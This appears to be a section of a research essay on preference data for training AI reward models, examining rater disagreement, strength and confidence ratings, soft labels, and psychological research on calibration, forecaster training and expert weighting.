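Strong disagreement is common in unfiltered data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those NVIDIA had left out of its release. They also analyzed MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs in which four raters judged each pair and marked their preference as significant or slight. For HelpSteer2, they worked out preference strength from the separate helpfulness scores, counting a one-point difference as slight and two or more points as significant.

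In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, the raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a significant preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, one rater significantly preferred A while another significantly preferred B. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

These shares don't measure how often a peer agrees with a "significant" rating compared with a "slight" one, because the four raters of each response pair form six pairs of people who could clash. But the shares do show that HelpSteer3's perfect agreement at high strength would not hold in the raw data.

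The reasons for the disagreement help explain why a strong rating may be a poor guide to other people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of the divided pairs and found that length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. In one pair, the prompt was whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. A rater who dislikes long answers could sincerely mark the short one as significantly better, and a rater who wants detail could mark the long one the same way. Both ratings would accurately reflect how much each rater cares, but neither would be a good predictor of the other rater's choice.

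By this account, strength ratings should predict agreement well when a pair differs mainly in something nearly everyone values, such as correctness, and poorly when it differs mainly in style. The results for screen types loosely fit this pattern, since people agreed most about forms, which have a clear purpose.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistent raters can shift the result, not just add noise that a developer could average away. Their data are ratings of single items on a 100-point scale, not comparisons, so they bear on strength ratings only indirectly. But they do show how unstable a rater's scores can be. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

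Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed harm ratings from 100 people and found that the more consistent half of the raters rated prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13 points on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, although the abstract presents them as the effect of filtering. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about half as much. Some of the gap may also be arithmetic, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for inconsistency. Removing raters at random would also flip some verdicts, because smaller panels are noisier, so the 18.6% is an upper estimate of the effect of inconsistency itself on the labels.

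Even so, the finding matters for anyone who wants to use strength ratings as weights. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a project can't screen for it at recruitment and has to show raters some of the same items twice to detect it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

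### Models as the second opinion

When a dataset has only one rating per pair, a developer can compare that rating with a model's prediction. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023, using comparisons it had held out from training. Its helpfulness reward model picked the same response as the rater in 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure". On safety data, a separate safety model's agreement with raters fell from 94.3% to 55.3% across the same labels.

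This decline covers four levels and is steeper and more regular than in the human comparisons, but it is harder to interpret. When the model and the rater disagree, the model may be wrong, so the figures probably understate how often another person would agree. Meta also trained these models to separate strongly rated pairs by a larger margin, which may have helped them most on those pairs. At the lowest level, the model did little better than chance, either because the raters' choices were close to random or because they depended on something the model could not detect.

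A small study, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026), asked raters for confidence instead of strength. For each of 100 comparisons, two raters decided which of two stories was more similar to a third and reported their confidence from 1 to 5. The two raters agreed on 86% of the comparisons. GPT-5 also gave its choice and confidence. In the 69 comparisons where GPT-5 reported the highest confidence, it agreed with 97% of the raters who reported a 5, 95% of those who reported a 4, and 67% of the least confident.

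On the remaining comparisons, human confidence predicted agreement poorly. Where GPT-5 reported a 4, it agreed with confident raters only at chance level, and somewhat more often with unsure ones. With 31 comparisons spread over several confidence levels, this reversal may well be noise.

The instructions in this study also show how hard it is to separate confidence from strength. Thennal and Hatzel told raters to report how sure they were of their choice, not how similar the stories were. But they defined the top levels as "strong confidence" and added that one story is "clearly and distinctly more similar", which describes the size of the difference. A rater who was certain about a small difference would not have known which number to give.

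### An order without fixed probabilities

The table sets the strongest rating in each study beside the weakest.

| Data | Criterion | Strongest rating | Weakest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Same person after three days | 73.9% | 58.6% |
| Peng and colleagues | Majority of 20 people | 77.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 2, helpfulness | Reward model's prediction | 80.7% | 54.7% |
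| Khorasani and colleagues | Another rater, filtered data | 100% | 96.35% |

Strong ratings go with higher agreement in every row. The filter guarantees this in the last row, but the pattern also holds in the others, which cover three different criteria and three kinds of material. A developer who only needs to know which pairs are more likely to be clear-cut therefore has some reason to trust the order of the ratings.

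Apple's conversion gives its top rating a label of 0.95 and its bottom rating 0.65. No unfiltered human comparison here comes close to 95% agreement, and agreement for weak ratings ranges from 55% to 67% depending on the criterion. Apple's raters, prompts and instructions may well produce different rates, which is a reason to measure them rather than rely on figures from another project.

The strength ratings also predict agreement less well than the percentages suggest. Resolution lowered the invented rater Omar's Brier score by 0.04. For the strength ratings of Peng and colleagues' participants, the reduction is only 0.002 if we count a choice as right when it matches the majority. Without the ratings, the best prediction is a 70% chance of a match for every choice, which gives a Brier score of 0.212. Using the ratings lowers it to 0.210. The gain is small because three quarters of the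 judgments fall in the weak category, where the match rate of 67% is close to the average.

Part of the loss may come from pooling raters who use the words differently, and correcting for each rater could recover that part. One participant chose "much better" about 94% of the time, and another chose plain "better" 99.5% of the time. If both match the majority at about the average rate, the first person's "much better" and the second person's "better" each match it about 70% of the time. Labels based on the pooled figures would be 0.78 for the first person and 0.67 for the second. The first person's vote would then influence the model more on nearly every pair, only because the two use the words differently.

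## How well do people judge their own certainty when choosing between two options?

One problem with the label "much better" is that raters interpret it differently. Percentages at least have an agreed meaning, and psychologists have collected them for decades by asking two-choice questions with known answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. The person picks an answer, then gives the probability that it is right, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). Raters who choose between two responses and report their confidence are doing the same task, but without an answer key.

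### Confidence moves less than accuracy

People usually overestimate how often they are right. In a 1977 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, participants were 72.4% sure of their answers on average and got 63.8% of them right. When people say they are 90% sure, they are typically right 70–80% of the time. A calibration curve plots the share of right answers against reported confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, but the curves from such experiments are usually flatter.

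How far confidence exceeds accuracy depends on how hard the questions are. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), an early version of the standard review, compares 16 experiments. The share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were less confident on harder questions (the two averages correlate at 0.91), but their confidence fell by only about four percentage points for every ten-point drop in accuracy. They were therefore overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

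People can look well calibrated on questions that are neither very easy nor very hard for them. When a group of graduate students took a long quiz, the weaker students got 85% of the easy questions right and were 82% sure of their answers, while the stronger students got 69% of the hard questions right and were 71% sure. But the weaker students were still 68% sure on the hard questions, which was far too high, and the stronger students were underconfident on the easy ones.

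Some tasks were nearly impossible. Participants had to say whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch, or whether a stock would be up or down in three weeks. They were right 53% and 47% of the time, respectively, and their confidence showed no calibration. To be calibrated, they would have had to report 50% confidence almost every time, which few people seem willing to do.

Expertise didn't help beyond producing more right answers. Psychology graduate students got 76% right on both psychology and general-knowledge questions, and they were no better calibrated in their own field. (Weather forecasters are an exception, and they get constant practice.)

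### Bias, trick questions or noise

One explanation, proposed by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), is that people search their memory mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen. This bias would explain overconfidence, but it does not easily explain how people judge easy questions, where they would have to stop favoring their own answers or even doubt them too much.

In the early 1990s, Gigerenzer, Juslin and others blamed overconfidence on the choice of questions. Someone asked which of two cities is larger might pick the one with a famous soccer team. This clue works for most pairs of cities, and the person's confidence reflects how often it works. But quiz writers like surprising facts, so they pick too many pairs for which the clue fails.

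Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested this using results from earlier studies. They divided the question sets into those drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world, and all others.

| Questions | Sets | Average confidence | Average share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 95 | 73% | 64% |
| Drawn at random | 35 | 73% | 72% |

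People were equally confident on the selected and random question sets, but almost all the overconfidence was in the selected sets. Griffin and Tversky had objected in 1992 that random questions might be easier, in which case the difference would be an instance of the hard-easy effect. So Juslin and colleagues compared hard sets of equal difficulty, on which people got about 65% right. Overconfidence was 10 points for the selected sets and 5 points for the random ones. Selection therefore seems to matter, but it doesn't explain all the overconfidence, and only 12 random sets were hard enough for this comparison.

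The remaining explanation is random error in people's reports of their confidence. Some studies of probability judgment find that people are too cautious, and others find that they are too sure. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed that random error can produce both results, even if the underlying beliefs are perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a rater judges 400 pairs. The rater's true confidence is 60% on 300 close pairs and 80% on 100 clearer ones, and both numbers match the rater's accuracy. But a quarter of the time, the rater carelessly reports the other number. The rater then says 80% for 75 clear pairs and 75 close ones, and is right on only 70% of these. Across all 400 pairs, average reported confidence is 67.5% and accuracy is 65%, so the rater looks overconfident. But on the 100 clear pairs, average reported confidence is 75%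 and accuracy is 80%, so the rater looks underconfident.

The average overconfidence in this example comes from the large number of close pairs. If there were as many clear pairs as close ones, the errors would cancel in the average, though people who reported 80% confidence would still be right only 75% of the time.

Noise also helps explain the hard-easy effect, because errors at either end of the scale can only push reported confidence toward the middle. How researchers measure the effect is also a problem, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. A group that scores poorly through bad luck will therefore look overconfident, and its questions will look hard.

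Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in the random question sets from their own laboratory. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every ten-point rise in accuracy. With the corrections, it fell by 2.0 points, with a margin of error of 2.7, so there may be no hard-easy effect left in these data.

Harvey (1997) objects that people who attribute overconfidence to random error are using the word in a quite different sense from the one psychologists had set out to explain, and argues that no single theory covers all the findings. The distinction matters less to a developer, because a soft label of 0.8 is too high for choices that are right 70% of the time, whether the cause is wishful thinking or random error.

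### What this predicts for close preference pairs

Preference pairs are often hard, in that people disagree about which option is better. Two participants in Peng and colleagues' study agreed on only 62.4% of the phone screens. If people's confidence in their preferences follows the same pattern as their confidence in quiz answers, they would report a little over 70% confidence on such pairs, about ten points higher than the chance that a peer would choose the same option.

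All three explanations predict overconfidence on close pairs, but they differ about where else it should appear and what would reduce it.

If people favor evidence for their own choice, they should be overconfident on clear pairs too. Asking them twice or asking more people wouldn't correct this, because every report would be biased.

If noise causes raters' overconfidence, their highest confidence reports should be the most inflated, and averaging several reports on the same pair should help. The overconfidence would get worse as models improve and the two responses become harder to tell apart, even if raters stay just as careful.

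If overconfidence comes from how questions are selected, then whether raters are overconfident depends on how the developer picks the pairs. Raters have learned from ordinary reading that well-organized text, for example, tends to be accurate. Their confidence might be about right on pairs drawn at random from ordinary use, but it would be too high on trick questions, such as pairs the developer chose because a polished response contains a hidden error.

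### Koriat's model: confidence as agreement among considerations

These explanations barely cover where a feeling of confidence comes from, but Koriat offers a simple account in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012). The rater with two explanations of why the sky is blue is again a useful example.

1. Many considerations could bear on the choice. A is short, B is more exact, a child won't know the word "wavelength", and so on. Each one favors A or B.
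2. The rater thinks of only a few, more or less at random. Koriat tentatively assumes about seven, partly because people who had to list reasons gave about three and presumably had others that they couldn't put into words.
3. The rater chooses the response that most of these favor.
4. The rater feels as sure as the considerations agree. Seven out of seven feels certain, and four against three feels like a guess.

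In this model, confidence measures how likely the rater would be to make the same choice after thinking of a new set of considerations. This makes it closer to a measure of reliability, though people take it as a sign that they are right.

Suppose 70% of considerations favor A, and each rater thinks of seven. Then 87% of raters choose A. Six or seven considerations favor A for 33% of raters, while six or seven favor B for only 0.4%. On average, raters who choose A have 74% of their considerations on their side, and raters who choose B have 61%. So the model predicts that people who make the popular choice will be more certain, even if they don't know it is popular.

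The model also shows what soft labels would measure. If all the raters report the share of considerations on their side as their confidence, the average label is

0.87 × 0.74 + 0.13 × 0.39 = 0.70.

The average label is 70%, which is the share of considerations that favor A, but 87% of raters prefer A. The average label is therefore 17 points too low as an estimate of how many people prefer A, even though the raters reported their own state of mind accurately. It might be a better guide to how close the decision is, but only if every consideration deserves equal weight, which is an assumption of the model.

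Nobody can observe the considerations directly, and Koriat acknowledges that other theories could be adapted to make the same predictions. But the central prediction has held up well. In one experiment, 100 people matched pairs of opposites in languages they didn't know with their English equivalents. For 71 of the 85 pairs, those who chose the more popular match were more confident than those who chose the other one. This might have happened because confident people tend to choose popular answers, so in a later study of general knowledge Koriat put everyone's confidence reports on a common scale. The gap in confidence was about the same.

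### Sure of the popular answer, even when it is wrong

In a 1975 experiment, people guessed the right match for foreign words 58% of the time. Their most confident guesses were right more often (66%) than their least confident ones (54%). It was unclear how they could tell when they were right about a language they had never heard. Koriat suspected that their confidence depended on whatever made a match appealing to most people, and that the appealing match was usually correct.

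To separate the two, Koriat needed questions that most people get wrong. In the 2008 study, 41 students answered 105 general-knowledge questions, including many that he expected to mislead them. A clear majority chose the right answer on 35 questions and the wrong answer on 13. For each student, Koriat measured how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.47 on the 35 questions and −0.24 on the 13, so on the misleading questions, students were more likely to be wrong when they were more confident. The same pattern appeared in both the more and the less knowledgeable halves of the group.

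On the 13 misleading questions, students were right 23% of the time and 69% sure. On the 57 questions with no clear majority, they were right 53% of the time and 65% sure. A developer who kept only high-confidence judgments would therefore tend to keep those on misleading questions and discard those on questions with no clear majority.

On the misleading questions, students who chose the right answer were about 66% sure, and those who chose the wrong one were about 70% sure. If these answers were used for training, hard labels would give the right answer an average of 0.23. Soft labels would give it about 0.38, which is less wrong, but only because any expression of doubt moves the average toward one half. Weighting each vote by confidence would give it about 0.22, slightly worse than ignoring confidence.

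The same thing could happen with AI responses. If most raters take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, or length as a sign of care, nearly everyone will think of these cues. In the medicine pair, A might say in three confident paragraphs that the drugs are safe, while B gives a short, hesitant warning. Most raters would then choose A and feel sure, because most of what they thought of favored A. The few who chose B would feel less sure, because they would also have noticed how good A sounds. Adding more raters who judge this way would make the wrong answer look more certain. High confidence and high agreement would not show that a response is correct, since the same misconception can produce both.

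### Choosing between a dog and a cat

Preferences have no correct answers, so Koriat's study of everyday preferences tested the model against how consistently people repeated their choices and how often they agreed with each other. Forty-one students answered 60 questions, such as whether they would rather adopt a dog or a cat, or use a pen or a pencil. They answered the full list three times on one day and twice more a week later, rating their confidence from 0 to 100 each time.

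Koriat's students repeated their first choice 97% of the time, though all but one changed at least one answer. In the study of AI responses, people repeated only 68% of their preferences after three days. Most people have known for years whether they prefer dogs, whereas a rater sees each pair of responses for the first time. Some of Koriat's students may also have remembered their earlier answers.

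Confidence was good at predicting when a student's choice would differ from their usual one. First-round confidence averaged 82 for choices that students repeated at least twice in the four later rounds, and 51 for choices they repeated once or not at all. When a student chose one option in four rounds and the other in the fifth, confidence averaged 69 for the usual choice and 41 for the unusual one. All 26 students who could be compared this way were more confident in their usual choice.

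Other people's choices mattered much less. Koriat compared the two influences in 19 students who had made every combination of usual and unusual, popular and unpopular choices. Their confidence was 22 points higher when they made their usual choice, but only 5 points higher when they made the popular one. That 5-point difference could have been chance in a group that small, but a similar difference across all 41 students was reliable.

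A rater's confidence in a matter of taste therefore seems to be mostly information about that rater. It helps a developer who wants an assistant to learn one user's preferences, because it shows which preferences are likely to last. It is less useful for predicting how a whole population would choose.

In a sixth round, students guessed which option most of the others would prefer. Most of them guessed correctly on 49 of the pairs that Koriat analyzed. On the other 10, only 32% of guesses were right, and students were surer of their wrong guesses than of their right ones. So people can share a mistaken belief about each other's tastes, and their confidence doesn't reveal the mistake.

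### One set of reports, four verdicts

Whether people are overconfident also depends on what their confidence is supposed to predict. Koriat (2012) scored the same confidence reports against four criteria, using 36 general-knowledge questions and 36 questions about which of two lines was longer. The table shows average confidence minus the average outcome, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

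| Criterion | General knowledge | Line lengths |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | +12.4 | +15.9 |
| Another participant gives the same answer | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Most participants give the same answer | −3.4 | −5.2 |
| The same person gives the same answer again | −12.8 | −7.1 |

Koriat deliberately included misleading questions, which inflates the first row. The order of the rows is more informative than the exact numbers. People were right less often than they expected, but they also changed their minds less often than their level of doubt would predict. Raters could therefore seem underconfident if a project checks them by showing them the same pairs twice, and overconfident if it compares their answers with those of experts.

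### Later work on subjective judgments

More recent studies have extended these results to other judgments that have no answer key. In *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* (2020), 57 people answered the same 132 true-or-false questions about themselves five times. Their confidence in an answer the first time predicted whether they would repeat it and whether other people would give it. Confidence was again more closely related to their own consistency than to agreement with others.

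The paper also describes an earlier study of political attitudes, in which both liberals and conservatives were more confident in an opinion when it was the majority view in the whole sample. Even people who disagree seem to draw on some of the same considerations. If this is true of raters, recruiting people with different tastes won't necessarily remove a misconception they share.

The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber use the term "cognitive uncertainty" for people's doubt about whether their own decision is the best one for them. For example, they ask people how much a lottery ticket is worth to them, and then how sure they are that its value to them is close to the amount they gave. When people are less sure, their answers vary less with the odds of winning and stay closer to the middle of the range.

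If raters behave the same way, doubt will affect their strength ratings even when nobody asks about confidence. A rater who thinks A is far better but isn't sure may tick "slightly better".

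## Do feedback, training and selection make people better calibrated?

Experiments on overconfidence usually test people who have little practice at giving probabilities, but weather forecasters practise every working day. The US National Weather Service has issued probabilities of rain nationwide since 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) drew on both routine forecasts and experiments, and concluded that forecasters could give calibrated probabilities, which meteorologists call "reliable", for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures.

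Calibration is unusually easy to learn in weather forecasting. A forecaster answers the same question hundreds of times a year, finds out within a day or so whether it rained, and can compare the forecasts with the results. Records of how often it rains in that place and season also provide a sensible starting estimate.

Calibration is only part of what makes a forecast useful, though. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that the Weather Service's rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in resolution, the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. Forecasters can learn from practice what "30%" should mean, but they need information about the weather to achieve resolution.

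### A randomized test in a forecasting tournament

Weather forecasters weren't randomly assigned to their working conditions, so their success doesn't show which conditions matter. The Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, ran randomized comparisons. Its volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports results for 199 questions over two years.

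Some volunteers got about 45 minutes of training in probability. It taught them to start from how often similar events happen, to average several estimates where they could, and to watch for overconfidence. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams that could share news and criticize each other's reasoning. After the first year, they put the 60 best performers, whom they called "superforecasters", into five elite teams.

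The table shows average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when people made the forecast. Lower scores are better. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so their scores on yes-or-no questions are twice what the method used for Ruth and Omar would give. Always saying 50% on these questions scores 0.50.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
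|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Probability training lowered the scores of people working alone by 6–10% in both years. The improvement was modest, but it took little effort and lasted through tournament seasons of eight to ten months. In the second-year teams, the benefit of training was clear only in the middle period.

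Training seems to have improved resolution more than calibration. The evidence for better calibration only just reached statistical significance in each year, while the evidence for better resolution was strong. Even untrained forecasters were fairly well calibrated, which left little to improve. The worst errors were in forecasts of 100%, which were right only about 70% of the time when made early while a question was open, and about 90% of the time near the end.

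The forecasters earned a flat fee, so these gains didn't depend on paying them for accuracy. They did see their own Brier scores, and public leaderboards showed the best scores.

*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports the most striking result, that the 60 superforecasters kept up their performance two years in a row. People picked for one good year usually do worse the next, because some of them were just lucky. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) analyzed 743 of the project's forecasters and also found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time.

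Some of the superforecasters' advantage must come from skill, but the comparison doesn't show how much. They also had able teammates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. The researchers didn't leave a random half of the top performers in ordinary conditions, so the benefits of the elite teams may have hidden a decline in their performance.

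### What people learn from calibration training

The tournament training mixed advice about calibration with advice about forecasting. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested feedback on its own. In their first experiment, people completed 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each and got detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The two experiments together trained only 24 people.

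Ten more sessions added little, which suggests that people learned something simple, such as saying 100% less often. They carried it over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

Recent results are mixed. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2024), 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. This evidence comes from matching similar students after the fact, which is weaker than comparing randomized groups.

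Immediate, personal feedback doesn't reliably improve calibration. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, found no improvement, even in a group that saw a score after every answer and learned after each block of questions whether it had been over- or underconfident. People who were more open to evidence against their own views were better calibrated overall, but they didn't improve more than others.

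A developer can correct a rater's poor calibration afterwards, as with Omar, so training is worth most if it improves resolution.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Another approach is to find people who already judge uncertainty well. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s for risk studies on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanoes. These studies ask about quantities that nobody can measure in time, so the experts also answer about ten seed questions from their field. The experts don't know the answers to these questions, but the analyst does or soon will.

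For each quantity, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values divide the possible answers into four regions, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

1. **Accuracy.** Count how often the truth fell in each region. The expert's score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have results at least this far from the ideal. (It is a p-value. Statisticians multiply twice the number of seed questions by Σ s·ln(s/p), where s is the observed share in each region and p the ideal share, and look up the result in a chi-square table with three degrees of freedom.)
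2. **Informativeness.** Measure how narrow the expert's ranges are. Halving their width roughly doubles this score.
3. **Weight.** Multiply the two scores. Experts below a cutoff for accuracy get no weight, and the rest get weight in proportion to the product. The analyst sets the cutoff where the combined forecast scores best on the seed questions.

The accuracy score falls very quickly. The table shows the score for four invented experts who each answer ten seed questions and whose errors are split evenly between too high and too low.

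| Times the 90% range held the truth | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.002 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.000005 |

The expert in the first row would get about 230 times as much weight as the expert in the third row, even if the third-row expert's ranges were half as wide.

About three quarters of the experts in one large set of studies failed this test in their own fields. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that only 133 of 516 experts in 49 studies scored above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting the idea that someone is calibrated. With ten questions, the test is fairly lenient. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only six times can still pass, though one whose ranges contain it five times always fails. Experts can also fail because their middle values are consistently too high or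 too low, so the pass rate doesn't directly show how often their ranges contained the truth.

### Does picking the best experts pay off on new questions?

A method that weights experts to fit the seed questions will look good on those questions. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested whether Cooke's method also beats equal weighting on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Cooke's method did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

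Cooke objected, with good reason, that this test is biased against his method. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) illustrates the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses come up five heads and five tails. Both experts fit the results equally well, so they get equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If we remove one tail, the first expert fits the remaining tosses four times as well as the second. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, but the toss it has to predict is the removed tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the method does worse than the original 50% forecast every time.

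*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) instead split the seed questions in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other. Cooke's method, the classical model, won 20 of 26 comparisons. The largest update, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), set the weights on 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the rest. The classical model beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies.

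That is good evidence that selection helps, specifically by producing narrower ranges. On the new questions, the classical model's average accuracy score was 0.43, lower than the 0.54 for equal weights, but its narrower ranges gave it a higher combined score. The combined score is the product of accuracy and informativeness, and the method uses this same product to set its weights.

The effect on single best guesses is smaller than the 65% improvement that the 2020 paper reports over averaging the experts' middle values. That figure comes from an error ratio of 1.65, which means the typical error was 39% smaller. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights already made the error 32% smaller, so most of the gain came from using everyone's uncertainty and relatively little from picking the best judges.

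An individual expert's weight can also be very unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers recalculated the weights, leaving out three questions at a time. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and seven of those had weights that ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions were left out.

Researchers also disagree about how much experts really differ. To test whether the differences are just noise, Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the experts on each panel. If they were noise, a real panel's average accuracy score should exceed 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The test shows that an expert's answers in one sitting are related, but an expert having a bad day could produce the same result. *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*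 (Lin and Wang, 2008) found that overconfidence varied less between experts than between questions, and concluded that choosing experts by seed questions may gain little.

A labeling project should be careful about copying the classical model's score. Cooke describes two imaginary forecasters who each sort 1,000 days into ten equal groups, with forecast chances of rain from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains on days forecast below 50% and always rains on days forecast above 50%. The second is badly calibrated but scores much better on the Brier score, where lower is better, with 0.08 against the first's 0.17. Cooke uses this example to argue against scoring each forecast separately, because he wants probabilities that are accurate as stated. A developer who can correct the probabilities later should prefer the second forecaster, but the classical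 model would give that forecaster almost no weight.

### Which of these conditions do preference raters have?

No published study appears to have trained preference raters to be calibrated and then measured whether their confidence reports improved. The summarization project came closest. Its researchers treated their own choices like the known answers to seed questions, but only to set a confidence cutoff for each rater.

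Like weather forecasters, raters make many similar judgments. A rater could easily get through the 200 judgments in one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's sessions. But the other conditions forecasters work under mostly don't apply to raters.

| Condition | Forecasters | Preference raters |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar judgments | Yes | Yes |
| An outcome that settles the question | Yes | Usually none |
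| A question that keeps its meaning | Yes | Only while the guidelines stay the same |
| Time to think and revise | Tournament questions stayed open for 102 days on average | Usually minutes |

The missing outcome is the most serious problem, because a rater who is wrong about a pair never finds out. Changing guidelines can also make old feedback misleading. If a developer starts telling raters to prefer shorter answers, pairs that used to divide them may become easy, and raters who had learned to report 60% confidence on those pairs should now report a higher number. Lack of time probably harms resolution most, since a hurried rater may not notice what makes a pair difficult.

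Part of the tournament training would be easy to adapt. It taught forecasters to start with how often similar events happen, and a project could similarly tell raters how often people agree on each type of prompt. With that information, Peng and colleagues' participants would have known to be less confident about login pages than about forms.

Teamwork is harder to apply to preference labeling than to forecasting. Forecasters in a team share facts about an event whose outcome doesn't depend on their opinions, but raters who discuss a pair may change the preferences the developer wants to measure. In the summarization project, the researchers agreed far more often on comparisons they had discussed. This is an improvement if the discussion uncovered factual errors, but if it only settled differences of taste, it removed disagreement that a soft label should record.

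### What could take the place of the rain?

A project could have a hidden panel judge some of the pairs in advance and use the panel's votes as the outcome. This feedback is in one respect better than what forecasters get, because a rater who says that 70% of people would choose A can learn immediately that only 55% of the panel did. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns only whether it rained, and needs many such forecasts to discover a bias. A panel of 20 gives only a rough estimate of how people would split, but the errors nearly cancel over 200 pairs.

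The work is manageable if many raters use the same pairs. Collecting 20 votes on each of 200 pairs takes 4,000 judgments. For a project with 100 raters, that is 40 judgments per rater, far fewer than the 200 each would make in the training itself.

The feedback has to match the question, so raters should practice estimating the panel's split. If they instead practiced estimating the chance that a random peer agrees with them, the soft labels would be biased toward one half.

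A project that keeps the raters who most often side with the panel's majority changes the population whose preferences it is measuring. Forecasting tournaments don't have this problem, because keeping the best forecasters doesn't change the events they predict. Suppose 30% of raters dislike long answers. They would be in the minority on every pair that length decides, the project would drop them, and the remaining raters would look nearly unanimous. Selecting raters by how well they predict the panel's split would be safer, because someone who dislikes long answers may still know that most people like them.

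A panel's votes also can't reveal a mistake that most of its members share, so using them as feedback would make raters surer of the wrong answer on the medicine pair. Expert panels have the same problem. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed 40 forecasting panels and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

Where correctness matters, a project could use pairs with a verifiable answer, such as two solutions to a math problem or two summaries of which one misstates the source. The rater would then get clear feedback. But good calibration on math problems may not carry over to judgments of tone or helpfulness, given how little Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training carried over to some other tasks. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the real ones. They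 cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

Raters' calibration also depends on which verifiable pairs they practice on. Pairs with errors planted in polished responses are easy to make and score, but raters who practiced mainly on them would learn to distrust good writing and would then report too little confidence on ordinary pairs. A fairer set would take pairs at random from the project's own prompts and keep those that an expert can check.

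## Which question should the rater be asked?

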